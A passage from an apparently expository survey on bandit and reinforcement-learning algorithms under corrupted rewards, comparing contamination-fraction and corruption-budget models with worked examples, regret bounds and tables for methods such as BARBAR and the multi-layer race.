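| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.80 |
| 0.49 | 0.961 | 0.98 |

When ε is small, a malicious adversary causes almost twice as much bias as the other two. Near the breakdown point, all three adversaries can move the median almost to the edge of the true distribution.

For other distributions, the size of U depends on how steeply F rises around the median. Altschuler and colleagues assume a rate of at least 1/(Bm), where m is the median distance of the true values from their own median and B is a constant that depends on the distribution's shape. A change in percentile then corresponds to a distance at most Bm times as large, so

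U = Bm × ε/(2(1 − ε)) for an oblivious or prescient adversary, and U = Bm × ε for a malicious one.

For the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], m is 1/2 and B is 4, which gives the values in the table.

With a finite sample, the learner has ordinary sampling error on top of U. In the uniform example with ε at 0.1, Altschuler and colleagues' bound puts the observed median within 0.165 of the true one after 10,000 samples, with 95% probability. The bound shrinks to 0.117 after a million samples, but it never falls below 0.111. By contrast, the error from a fixed corruption budget shrinks toward zero as the learner keeps playing the arm.

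The problem remains even when the tails are thin. Chen and colleagues note that even the mean of a normal distribution cannot be estimated with an error smaller than the order of εσ. For the salary survey, U is about 2,800 dollars per department, so false answers can make two departments look identical if their true medians differ by less than 5,600 dollars. If the medians differ by more than that, the number of answers Pat needs depends on the effective gap, which is the difference minus 5,600 dollars.

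The ranking can stay correct when false answers follow the same distribution in every department. Suppose the departments' true salary distributions also have the same shape and differ only in level. The observed medians are then all somewhat wrong, but the department with the highest true median still has the highest observed median or ties for it.

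## How far one model can be converted into the other

A guarantee for a corruption budget C usually implies one for a contamination fraction ε, because false rewards that arrive at a fixed rate add up to a predictable total. The reverse usually fails, because the total does not determine which rewards are false or how far off they are.

### From a fraction to a budget

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each round's reward is false with probability ε, independently of the other rounds. The number of false rounds out of T then follows a binomial distribution with mean εT and standard deviation √(ε(1 − ε)T). For a million rounds and ε = 0.01, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100. Each false reward is off by at most 1, so the total corruption is at most the number of false rounds, and C is about εT.

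Every round could be corrupted, so no cap below T holds on every run. A learner that needs a cap can assume one slightly above the mean. A budget of 10,400, for example, is four standard deviations above the mean, and the total exceeds it with a probability of less than one in 10,000. Gupta and colleagues' bound on expected regret needs no cap because it contains the expected value of C, which is at most εT.

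Independent coins also limit the share of false samples in every long stretch of the data. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022), which looks for the moments at which a source of data changes, gives a bound for all stretches of k consecutive samples at once. In a series of n samples, with probability at least 1 − β, the share of false samples in every such stretch is at most

ε + 1.7√(ε(1 − ε)) × √((log log 2n + 0.72 log(10.4n/β))/k)

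For a million samples with ε and β both at 0.01, no stretch of 10,000 contains more than about 1.7% false samples. An estimator that tolerates an adversary altering a chosen 1.7% of the samples therefore works on all of these stretches. Maity and Mitra (2025) use such an estimator in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*. Each reward their learner observes is false with probability ε, but they process the rewards with a trimmed mean designed for an adversary that alters a chosen fraction of the samples.

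The converted guarantee can be much weaker than necessary. The corruption term in Gupta and colleagues' general regret bound is of order KC, where K is the number of arms. They note that if corruption instead occurs independently in each round at a fixed rate ε, its effect on an elimination algorithm is to shift the arms' means by about ε, and the corruption term falls to order εT. With ten arms, a million rounds and ε at 0.01, the term is 10,000 instead of 100,000, ignoring constants.

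The two adversaries must also have the same information. Chen and colleagues let their adversary see the learner's action before it picks the false value, so the budget guarantee must also hold against an adversary that sees the action first. The guarantee in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* does.

### Separate coins for every arm

The conversion can go wrong when the definition of contamination gives every arm its own coin, as that of Altschuler and colleagues does. The usual budget counts the largest change to any arm in each round, including arms the learner doesn't play. With ten arms, independent coins and ε at 0.01, the probability that at least one arm's reward is false is

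1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

Over a million rounds, the total corruption can therefore reach about 96,000, although the learner observes only about 10,000 false rewards. With a hundred arms, about 63% of rounds contain a false reward on at least one arm.

Against an oblivious adversary, which fixes its distributions of false values in advance, this affects only how corruption is counted. The learner sees one arm per round, so its observations would have the same distribution if a single coin flip decided whether to corrupt all the arms. Altschuler and colleagues allow a shared coin, because they don't require the coins of different arms in the same round to be independent. C is then about εT again. Counting only changes to the arm played gives the same total, but the guarantee must then hold under that stricter count.

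### Rewards without a known range

If false values can be arbitrarily large, a single one can use up any budget. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) raises this objection to budget models in Bayesian optimisation, where a learner searches for the best setting of, say, a chemical process and each trial is expensive. The paper proposes limiting the number of false observations but not their size. Its algorithm gives full weight to observations within a certain distance of a reference value and progressively less to those further away.

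One version of the algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T as long as the number of false observations is at most of order T^(1/4). For a version that adapts its reference value to the data, the limit is of order T^(1/7). With a million trials, T^(1/4) is about 32, while a contamination fraction of 0.01 would produce 10,000 false observations. In experiments, the algorithms tolerated about T^(1/3) false observations, which would be 100 in a million trials. Limiting the number of false observations solves the problem of size, but these guarantees do not extend to a constant fraction of the trials.

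When the true rewards have a known range, the learner can restore the conversion by clipping observations to that range. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, true observations lie between −2 and 2, so after clipping, no false value can be off by more than 4. For other ranges, the budget becomes εT times the width of the range, which is too large to be very useful when the range is as wide as it is for the salaries.

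### From a budget to a fraction

The natural way to turn a budget C into a fraction is to divide it by the number of samples T. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* to compare their budget with earlier work on fractions. For a dataset of n episodes with H steps each, they set ε equal to the total corruption divided by nH, so a total of 100 over 1,000 episodes of ten steps gives an ε of 0.01. They also point out that their budget model includes a fixed fraction of false data as a special case. The reverse is not true, because C/T is only an average.

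Suppose an adversary has a budget of 10,000 in a run of a million rounds and falsifies every reward in the first 10,000 rounds. The corruption rate C/T is 1%, but the share of false rewards observed so far is 100% after 10,000 rounds and 50% after 20,000, and it falls to 1% only at the end. A learner that plays the arms equally often and compares medians has no guarantee for the first 20,000 rounds. A limit on the share so far, like the one Niss and Tewari use, would exclude this attack.

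The average can also conceal an attack on a single arm. Suppose the learner shows one ad in every 2,000th round, or 500 times in a million rounds. An adversary that knows the schedule can falsify all 500 of its rewards with a budget of 500. C/T is then 0.05%, but for this ad the fraction of false rewards is 100%. (Someone who tampers with a fixed dataset can do the same to the state and action with the fewest records.)

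Choosing arms at random largely prevents this if the adversary has to act before the draw. Gupta and colleagues prove that when the learner draws arms with fixed probabilities over a block of N rounds, a corruption budget of C moves an arm's average by at most about 2C/N, however rarely the learner plays that arm. With a budget of 500 and a block of a million rounds, this bound is about 0.001.

Finally, the adversary can change every reward slightly, so that 100% of the samples are false although C/T is small. Zhao and Tan use such a plan to prove a lower bound for linear bandits. In every round, their adversary shrinks the gap between two actions from Δ to 1/(4√T). This gap is too small to detect in T rounds, so the adversary does not have to reverse the order of the actions. The total corruption is just under TΔ/2. With a million rounds and an initial gap of 0.1, the adversary changes each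 action's mean by about 0.05 and leaves a gap of 0.00025.

Whether a small shift amounts to a small contamination fraction depends on the distribution of rewards. If an arm always pays exactly 0.50 and the adversary makes it pay 0.51, every sample is false and no fraction below 1 describes the change. But if the rewards are clicks, which are 0 or 1, raising the mean from 0.50 to 0.51 is the same as contamination with ε at 0.02 when every false value is 1:

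0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51

The fraction is 0.02 rather than 0.01 because half of the false 1s replace rewards that were already 1. In general, raising a click rate p by δ corresponds to ε = δ/(1 − p), and lowering it by δ corresponds to ε = δ/p.

These two formulas give very different answers for rare events. Suppose an ad has a click rate of 2%, so a million showings produce about 20,000 clicks. An adversary who sees the true rewards and has a budget of 10,000 can delete half of the clicks, which lowers the rate to 1%. Huber contamination with a fraction ε of 0.01 also produces about 10,000 false rewards, but if they are all 0, about 9,800 of them replace rewards that were already 0, so only about 200 clicks disappear. Halving the click rate this way would require an ε of 0.5. Only the malicious adversary of Altschuler and colleagues, whose coin can depend on the true value, could halve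 the rate with ε at 0.01. So C/T can understate the equivalent fraction even when the adversary treats every round and every arm alike.

### An error that fades and an error that stays

We can now compare how each model affects an arm's average reward. Let the learner observe n rewards of one arm, where the i-th reward is r_i + c_i, the true reward plus the change the adversary made. The observed average is then

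(r₁ + … + r_n)/n + (c₁ + … + c_n)/n

Under a corruption budget of C, the changes add up to at most C in either direction, so the second term is at most C/n. If C is fixed, this bound goes to zero as the learner collects more samples. Under Huber contamination, about εn of the changes are nonzero and each can be as large as 1, so the second term can be about ε for any n.

The table compares a budget of 100 with a contamination fraction of 0.01. The last column gives 0.5/√n, the largest possible standard deviation of the average of n uncorrupted rewards between 0 and 1.

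| Samples of the arm, n | Largest bias with C = 100 | Largest bias with ε = 0.01 (approximate) | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The budget allows a larger error than the fraction until the learner has C/ε samples, here 10,000, after which the fraction allows the larger error. The bias from a budget is proportional to 1/n, so it shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√n. After 4C² samples, here 40,000, the bias is smaller than the sampling error, and the learner's ordinary confidence interval is wide enough to cover most of the bias.

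This contrast assumes a fixed budget. If C grows in proportion to T and the learner plays only one arm, C/n stays constant and the two models give the same error. With several arms, the converted budget gives a worse bound. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner shows one ad 100,000 times in a million rounds. Converting ε into a budget of 10,000 guarantees only that the ad's average is within 0.1 of the truth. But only about 1,000 of the ad's rewards are false, so its average is off by at most about 0.01, apart from sampling error.

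The error of order ε also depends on the rewards being bounded. Maity and Mitra assume only that the true rewards have finite variance. They study Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and show that the error of their robust version falls at the usual rate of 1/√T until it reaches order √ε. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of this order.

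An example shows where the square root comes from. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose a learner observes a reward of 10 in 1% of rounds and 0 in the others. The true reward may always be 0, with the adversary's false value always 10. Or the true reward may be 10 with probability 0.01, with the adversary's false values following the same distribution. The true mean is 0 in the first case and 0.1, which is √ε, in the second. The variance of the true rewards is below 1 in both cases, and the learner cannot distinguish the two cases however much data it collects.

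### Equal corruption, unequal regret

A small example shows how much the conversion can lose. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which, and there are T = 10,000 rounds. A budget C of 1,000 and Huber contamination at a fraction ε of 0.1 both allow about 1,000 false rewards, since εT = 1,000.

With the budget, the adversary can make both arms return a reward of 0 for the first 1,000 rounds, which uses 1 unit per round. The learner sees only zeros and can do no better than guess. If each arm is equally likely to be the good one, the learner plays the bad arm in half of these rounds on average, so its regret is about 500. The coin-toss attack of Gupta and colleagues uses only half a unit per round on average, so it can hide the difference between the arms for 2,000 rounds and raise the regret to about 1,000.

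Under random contamination, the learner can play each arm 15 times and then stick with the one that has the higher average. The 15 pulls of the bad arm add 15 to the regret. The learner can choose wrongly only if at least 8 of the 15 rewards from one arm are false. The probability of this is about 3.4 in 100,000 for a given arm, and so at most about 6.7 in 100,000 for the two together. A wrong choice would add 9,970 to the regret over the remaining rounds, so the chance of one adds at most about 0.7 to the expected regret, for a total of about 16. Later false rewards have no effect because the learner no longer uses rewards to choose an arm.

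Random contamination is so much weaker here because the gap between the arms is large compared with ε. Suppose instead that the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.50. With ε at 0.1, an adversary that replaces each contaminated reward from the weaker arm with 1 raises that arm's observed rate to 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.55. For the better arm, it can draw the false values from the arm's true distribution, which leaves the rate at 0.55. The arms then look identical in all 10,000 rounds, and the learner's regret is about 250 whatever it does. An adversary with a budget of 1,000 can cause the same regret by turning a tenth of the weaker arm's zeros into ones, which uses about 500 units over the run. The two models therefore lead to similar regret when the gap is small enough for contamination to hide it, but the regret can differ greatly when the gap is larger.

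### Random and chosen locations in regression

Two adversaries that falsify the same fraction of a dataset can differ in strength, depending on whether they choose which samples to falsify, though for some problems the difference is small. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares an adaptive adversary, which inspects the data before choosing samples and values, with an oblivious one, which must choose both before seeing the data. The two are equally powerful when the task is to estimate the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution to within α, which requires on the order of d/α² samples against either.

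Canonne and colleagues prove that this equality does not hold when the learner only has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least α away from zero. With a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give about 1,000,000 samples against the adaptive adversary and about 215,000 against the oblivious one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also give evidence that the adaptive adversary's advantage disappears if the learner must use an efficient algorithm.

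In linear regression, the difference can determine whether learning is possible. Chen and colleagues consider responses that equal a weighted sum of known inputs, always between −R and R, plus noise of size σ. Under Huber contamination of the responses, their algorithm predicts the true responses with a root-mean-square error that falls to order εσ√log(1/ε) as the amount of data grows. No algorithm can do better than order εσ. Neither rate depends on R, so the learner can predict accurately even when the responses vary far more than the noise.

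Now suppose the adversary can choose which responses to falsify. Of 1,000 patients who take a drug, 50 carry a rare gene variant. The drug changes a carrier's blood pressure by either +10 or −10 points on average and has no effect on anyone else, so R is 10. If ε is 0.05, the adversary can replace all 50 carriers' responses with values that look like everyone else's. The data are then the same whether the true effect is +10 or −10. Any estimate of the effect is at least 10 points away from one of these values, so in one of the two cases the squared error, averaged over all 1,000 patients, is at least 0.05 × 10² = 5. In general, Chen and colleagues show that an adversary who chooses the locations can force an average squared error of order εR², however small the noise is.

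When the corrupted locations are random, only two or three of the 50 carriers' responses are false on average, and the rest show clearly whether the effect is positive or negative. Choosing the locations helps the adversary so much because a small group of patients supplies all of the information about the effect, whereas every sample is equally informative when estimating a mean. A bandit with a rarely played arm resembles the regression problem, since the few rewards from that arm are the only evidence about it.

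Corrupting records at random is not enough to protect the learner if the adversary can also alter the inputs. Suppose each patient's record is false with probability 0.05, and the adversary may change both the response and the entry for the gene variant in a false record. If the true effect is +10, an average of 47.5 genuine carriers remain. The adversary turns an equal number of false records into carriers with an effect of −10 and makes the few remaining false records look like non-carriers. The learner sees as many carriers with a rise as with a fall, and it would see the same if the true effect were −10 and the adversary did the reverse. Chen and colleagues prove that the error is again of order εR².

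Earlier work on regression with altered inputs avoids this result by assuming that the inputs are spread fairly evenly. A typical condition is that an input's average fourth power is at most a constant times the square of its average square. If a share ε of patients carry a gene variant, coded as 1 for carriers and 0 for others, the ratio of the first quantity to the second is 1/ε. This ratio is 20 in this example and grows without limit as the variant becomes rarer.

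## Regret when total corruption is capped

The early attack on the elimination algorithm, in which bots delete about 265 clicks and the learner loses nearly 100,000, works at any horizon. While the bots turn every click on the better ad into a 0, the observed averages are 0 and 0.5. The learner drops the better ad once the two intervals separate. With a half-width of √(2 log T/n), this happens when

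2 × √(2 log T/n) < 0.5, which gives n > 32 log T

For a million rounds, this is 442 showings of each ad. For a hundred million rounds, it is 589. The bots therefore need to delete only about 90 more clicks, but the learner loses nearly ten million clicks.

UCB never drops an arm, but the attack takes even fewer deleted clicks against it. UCB shows the better ad only while the upper end of that ad's interval is above the other ad's upper end, which almost never falls below 0.5. After at most 8 log T showings without a click, here about 110, the better ad's upper end is below 0.5, and the bots have deleted about 66 clicks. UCB then stops showing the better ad, so that ad's upper end cannot rise again.

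### Wider confidence intervals

A learner that knows a limit C on the total corruption can make room for it. The adversary can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues widen each interval by that amount. The half-width becomes

√(L/n) + C/n, with L = log(2KT/δ)

where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval now contains the true mean, and the learner never drops the best arm.

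To see what the extra width costs, consider a bad arm with gap Δ after the learner has played it and the best arm n times each. The observed averages can be closer together than the true means by up to 2√(L/n) + 2C/n, and the two half-widths add up to the same amount. The intervals are therefore sure to separate once

4√(L/n) + 4C/n < Δ

It is enough for each term to be below Δ/2. The sampling term needs n > 64L/Δ², and the corruption term needs n > 8C/Δ. The learner thus plays the bad arm at most about 64L/Δ² + 8C/Δ times and loses Δ each time, which gives a regret of

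64L/Δ + 8C

The gap cancels in the corruption term because the corruption error shrinks like 1/n after n plays. Halving the gap doubles the number of plays needed to bring this error below the gap, but each of those plays adds half as much regret. Lykouris and colleagues state their theorem with C/Δ, then remark that C alone is enough.

In the two-ad example with C = 265, the half-width after 442 showings is 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85, so the early attack no longer comes close to separating the intervals. If the bots have used up their budget by then, the learner drops the worse ad after about 24,000 showings of each and loses about 2,400 clicks. The extra width also slows the learner on clean data, where it needs about 20,000 showings of each ad instead of the 11,000 it needs with ordinary intervals.

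### Sub-sampling and the multi-layer race

To avoid this extra regret on clean data, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and each copy keeps its own averages. The adversary must choose the corruption before the learner picks a copy, so a total corruption of C puts only about one unit into the slow copy's data. The slow copy's confidence intervals then need an allowance of order (log T)/n instead of C/n. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has dropped every arm, the learner plays any arm that the slow copy still keeps.

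On clean data, the regret is of the usual order, log T/Δ per bad arm. Under attack, the fast copy may settle on a bad arm and play it until the slow copy has collected enough data to reject it. The slow copy needs on the order of log T/Δ² plays of that arm but moves only once every C rounds, so the wait and the regret both grow by a factor of about C. In the two-ad example, the slow copy needs at least 22,000 moves, which at one move every 265 rounds takes 5.8 million rounds, longer than the run. With a gap of 0.5, it would take about 234,000 rounds.

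The multi-layer race extends this idea to an unknown C. It has about log T copies, called layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). For C = 265, layer 9 is the first one slow enough to see at most about one unit of corruption, since the learner uses it once every 512 rounds. Any arm that a layer drops is also dropped from all faster layers. The regret is at most of order

Σ [KC log(KT/δ) + log T]/Δ × log(KT/δ)

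summed over the bad arms. C still multiplies log T/Δ.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues turned the product into a sum with an algorithm called BARBAR (Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse). BARBAR never drops an arm. It runs in epochs of increasing length, and in each one it plays the apparently bad arms a few times in case they are better than they look. Epoch m works as follows.

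1. For each arm, the learner has an estimate of its gap from the previous epoch. It plans λ/(estimate)² plays of the arm, where λ is a constant that depends only logarithmically on K, 1/δ and log T.
2. The length N of the epoch is the sum of the planned plays. In each round the learner draws an arm at random, in proportion to the planned plays.
3. At the end, it divides each arm's total observed reward in this epoch by the planned number of plays to get an average.
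4. It subtracts a sixteenth of the old gap estimate from each average and takes the largest result as a benchmark.
5. The new gap estimate for each arm is the benchmark minus the arm's average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

Suppose three arms have true means of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the gap estimates from epoch 3 are 0.125, 0.2 and 0.5. Epoch 4 then has (64 + 25 + 4)λ = 93λ rounds. On clean data, ignoring sampling error, the benchmark is 0.8 − 0.125/16 ≈ 0.792. An adversary could lower the first arm's rewards by an average of 0.3 throughout the epoch. The arm would then average 0.5, and the benchmark would fall to 0.5875.

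| Arm | Plays in epoch 4 | New gap estimate (clean) | Plays in epoch 5 (clean) | New gap estimate (attacked) | Plays in epoch 5 (attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean 0.8) | 64λ | 0.063 | 256λ | 0.088 | 131λ |
| 2 (mean 0.6) | 25λ | 0.192 | 27λ | 0.063 | 256λ |
| 3 (mean 0.3) | 4λ | 0.492 | 4λ | 0.288 | 12λ |

After the attack, the learner favours the second arm in epoch 5 but still gives the first arm a third of the plays. If the adversary does nothing more, the averages from epoch 5 are accurate, and in epoch 6 the learner goes back to playing mostly the first arm. The attack used 0.3 × 93λ, or about 28λ, of the budget. It raised the regret in epoch 5 from about 7λ to 57λ, so each unit of corruption added a little under two units of regret.

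The general proof rests on how fast the learner forgets. It uses only averages from the previous epoch, and old corruption can affect these calculations only through the gap estimates. Gupta and colleagues show that this influence shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch, while the number of plays that a wrong estimate can cause grows by a factor of 4. The damage from one unit of corruption is therefore at most a series whose terms halve from epoch to epoch, and its sum is a constant for each arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

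KC + Σ (log T/Δ) × log((K/δ) log T)

The constants in the proof are large. With three arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 11,000, so epoch 4 alone would last longer than the whole run.

This algorithm can actually incur the factor K in the corruption term. Suppose one arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. After several clean epochs, the learner plays almost only the good arm. The adversary then sets that arm's reward to 0 for one whole epoch, so C is the length of the epoch. All arms now look equally good, and in the next epoch the learner plays each of them at least about C times, which adds about (K − 1)C to the regret. A learner that knows C can avoid this. Gupta and colleagues have it run the elimination algorithm with epochs of length at least order C, filled out with extra plays of the leading arm. Every epoch is then too long for the adversary to overwhelm,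 and the corruption term falls to order C.

### Lower bounds

Every algorithm must incur some regret proportional to C. In the earlier example, where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the adversary causes a regret of C/2 by hiding the difference between the arms for C rounds, or about C with the coin-toss attack. Gupta and colleagues note that a lower bound of order C holds even if the learner knows C in advance.

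This argument depends on measuring regret by the true means. If regret is computed from the corrupted rewards, an algorithm designed for fully adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, keeps it to order √T (up to the dependence on K) whatever C is. Gupta and colleagues reconcile the two results using the coin-toss attack, where a learner that guesses loses half a unit per round on average when the rewards are genuine, but gains half a unit when they are swapped, because the truly better arm then gives a reward of 0. The gains cancel the losses only if regret includes the corrupted rewards.

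Lykouris and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's regret on every clean two-armed problem is at most a constant times log T/Δ, then for some values of C, an attack with total corruption C causes regret of order C on the corrupted rewards with constant probability. Such values exist between T^0.3 and T^0.4, for example, and between other powers of T below T.

A learner with so little regret on clean data rarely plays the arm it estimates to be worse. With a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, regret of log T/Δ allows only about 55 plays of that arm. If we split the run into 20 periods, each twice as long as the last, the learner plays the arm fewer than three times per period on average. The adversary picks a period with very few such plays. In a problem where the neglected arm is actually better, it corrupts that arm's rewards in every round before that period to make the arm look worse,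 then stops. The learner may see nothing unusual in its few plays of the arm during the period, and it keeps losing Δ per round for about as many rounds as came before.

### How much corruption is nearly free

On the hardest problems without corruption, where the gaps are about √(K/T), even the best algorithm has regret of order √(KT). BARBAR's corruption term, KC, is no larger than this when C is at most √(T/K). With T = 1,000,000 and K = 10, the regret without corruption is about 3,200 and the limit on C is about 316, which is 0.03% of the rounds if each corrupted round uses one unit of the budget. On the same problems, the regret bound for the multi-layer race is of order K^1.5 × C√T, which exceeds the number of rounds once C reaches 32.

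The tolerance is smaller on easier problems because the clean regret is lower. If nine of the ten arms have a gap of 0.5, the sum of log T/Δ is about 250, and KC reaches that value at C = 25.

A guarantee of this form is easier to get if only the worst case matters. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* bounds the regret of Exp3 by √(KT log K), up to constants. This bound also holds for corrupted rewards, and measuring regret with the true means instead adds at most 2C, so the clean regret is at most about √(KT log K) + 2C. The table compares the two bounds for ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants in both and the extra logarithms in BARBAR's.

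| Total corruption C | C/T | BARBAR, worst case: √(KT) + KC | Exp3: √(KT log K) + 2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| 316 | 0.03% | 6,300 | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 103,000 | 25,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | no guarantee | 205,000 |

So BARBAR has the advantage when gaps are large, because its regret on clean data then grows only with powers of log T, while Exp3's guarantee stays at 4,800 however easy the problem is.

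Later algorithms combine the two strengths. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, prove bounds of the form U + √(UC) for regret on corrupted losses, where U is the bound for clean data. For a bandit, which is a Markov decision process with one state and one step, their U is of order K log²T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. Since √(UC) is at most (U + C)/2, the regret on clean losses is of order U + C, without the factor K on C. This result applies to expected regret and requires a unique best arm. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, credit Zimmert and Seldin with an earlier improvement of this kind for bandits, under the same two conditions.

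A threshold of about √T also matters for statistical inference. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* modifies Exp3 so that, after the run, ordinary confidence intervals for the arms' means remain valid when total corruption is below √T. In exchange, the modified algorithm's regret is √T times a power of log T.

### Linear bandits

A linear contextual bandit is a linear bandit whose set of available actions changes from round to round. The standard algorithm again fits d weights by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty. A single false reward can do a lot of harm if the action has unusual features, because few other observations help estimate the same weights. Wei and colleagues show that a straightforward extension of the standard algorithm can suffer regret of order √(CT) when C of T rounds are corrupted. For 100 corrupted rounds in a million, this is about 10,000.

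He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, solve the problem by giving less weight to observations about which the learner was uncertain. Let b be the uncertainty about the chosen action's reward, computed from its features and the earlier data. The learner gives the observation a weight of

w = min(1, α/b)

A false reward that is off by c then adds at most w × b × |c| ≤ α|c| to the error of the fitted coefficients, measured on the scale that the bonus uses. All the corruption together adds at most αC. Without the weighting, the standard analysis bounds this error only by a term of order C, which multiplies the bonus in every round and leads to a regret term of order C√T.

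If the noise is of size 1 and α is √d/C, the corruption error is at most √d, about as large as the error from ordinary noise. The learner pays for this by learning more slowly about unfamiliar actions. In the rounds with reduced weights, the uncertainties add up to at most about d/α = √d × C. The regret is this sum times an error of order √d, so these rounds cost about dC. The total, up to logarithmic factors, is

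d√T + dC

The corruption term stays below the clean term until C reaches √T, which is 1,000 over a million rounds. Earlier algorithms for this problem had a dC√T term, so even a constant amount of corruption could multiply the regret. When every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least Δ, the bound improves to d²/Δ + dC.

He et al. allow strong corruption, where the adversary sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward. Bogunovic et al. proved that regret of order dC is unavoidable against such an adversary, even if the learner knows C. To see where the factor d comes from, suppose there are d unrelated arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the adversary changes the reward to 0. The learner has to play the good arm C times to exhaust the budget, and since it does not know which arm that is,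 it has to play most of the others about as often. An adversary that had to act before the learner drew an arm would use up its budget in C rounds, whichever arms the learner played.

The rewards can also be adversarial. In an adversarial linear bandit, the true weights may change every round, and the learner competes with the best fixed action. Corruption is added to these rewards, and the learner cannot treat it as a change in the weights because it may depend on the chosen action and need not be linear in the features. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC. Di and Gu reduce it to d√T + dC, the same rate as for fixed weights, in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Their algorithm estimates rewards without dividing by the probability of the chosen action, so corrupting rarely chosen actions does no extra damage. The algorithm needs a finite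 set of actions. The learner has to replace a continuous set with a grid whose size grows exponentially in d, so no efficient algorithm with this rate is known for continuous sets.

One unit of corruption can add more regret when rewards are not linear or the noise is extreme. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* covers click probabilities that follow an S-shaped logistic curve. The corruption term in its regret bound is dC multiplied by up to κ, which is one divided by the curve's smallest slope. If click rates can be as low as 2%, the slope there is 0.02 × 0.98, and κ is about 51. The paper's lower bound is only dC, so nobody knows whether κ is necessary.

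*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) allows noise with infinite variance. If only the noise's moment of order 1.5 is finite, the corruption term is dC × T^(1/6), which is ten times dC over a million rounds. If the variance is finite, the term is dC.

### Episodic reinforcement learning

In a Markov decision process, the adversary may corrupt both the rewards and the transitions between states. Elimination works poorly in this setting. If a reward appears only after the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps, a learner that picks uniformly among the actions it has not yet eliminated finds the reward about once in a million episodes. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the regret of naive elimination can be exponential in the length of the episode. They combine the multi-layer race with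 optimistic planning, which directs exploration towards promising states, and obtain the first guarantee for corrupted rewards and transitions. Here C is the number of corrupted episodes, and it again multiplies √T in the regret bound.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made the dependence on C additive for problems with finitely many states, but its algorithm is computationally inefficient and its bound contains C². Wei and colleagues then achieved a regret bound of √T + C with an efficient algorithm. This matches a lower bound by Wu and colleagues, up to factors that do not depend on C or T. The table gives each bound for a million episodes, ignoring the number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode.

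| Algorithm | Bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | √T + C² | 11,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues, linear features, efficient | √((1 + C)T) | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Wei and colleagues, finitely many states | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

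With finitely many states, Wei and colleagues also replace the √T term in the regret bound with 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller, where Δ is the gap in value between the best and second-best policies. For linear features, they prove a regret bound of √T + C, but only with an algorithm that is too slow to run. None of their algorithms needs to know C.

Corrupted transitions are much harder to handle than corrupted rewards. If the transitions are fixed, a learner can keep its regret on the observed losses to order √T even when an adversary chooses all of the losses, and the 2026 algorithm of Li and colleagues does so without knowing the transitions. Wei and colleagues cite a proof that sublinear regret is impossible in general when an adversary also controls the transitions. No algorithm can then play the role that Exp3 plays for bandits with adversarial losses, so the natural goal is a guarantee that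 weakens gradually as C grows.

### Why a budget fits regret

Regret and total corruption are both sums over rounds. In the additive bounds, each unit of corruption adds at most a fixed amount of regret, such as 2 for Exp3 or about d for a linear bandit, no matter when the corruption occurs. A bound of the form √T + C also holds at every level of corruption. It gives the usual rate on clean data and allows a loss in every round when the data are corrupt throughout.

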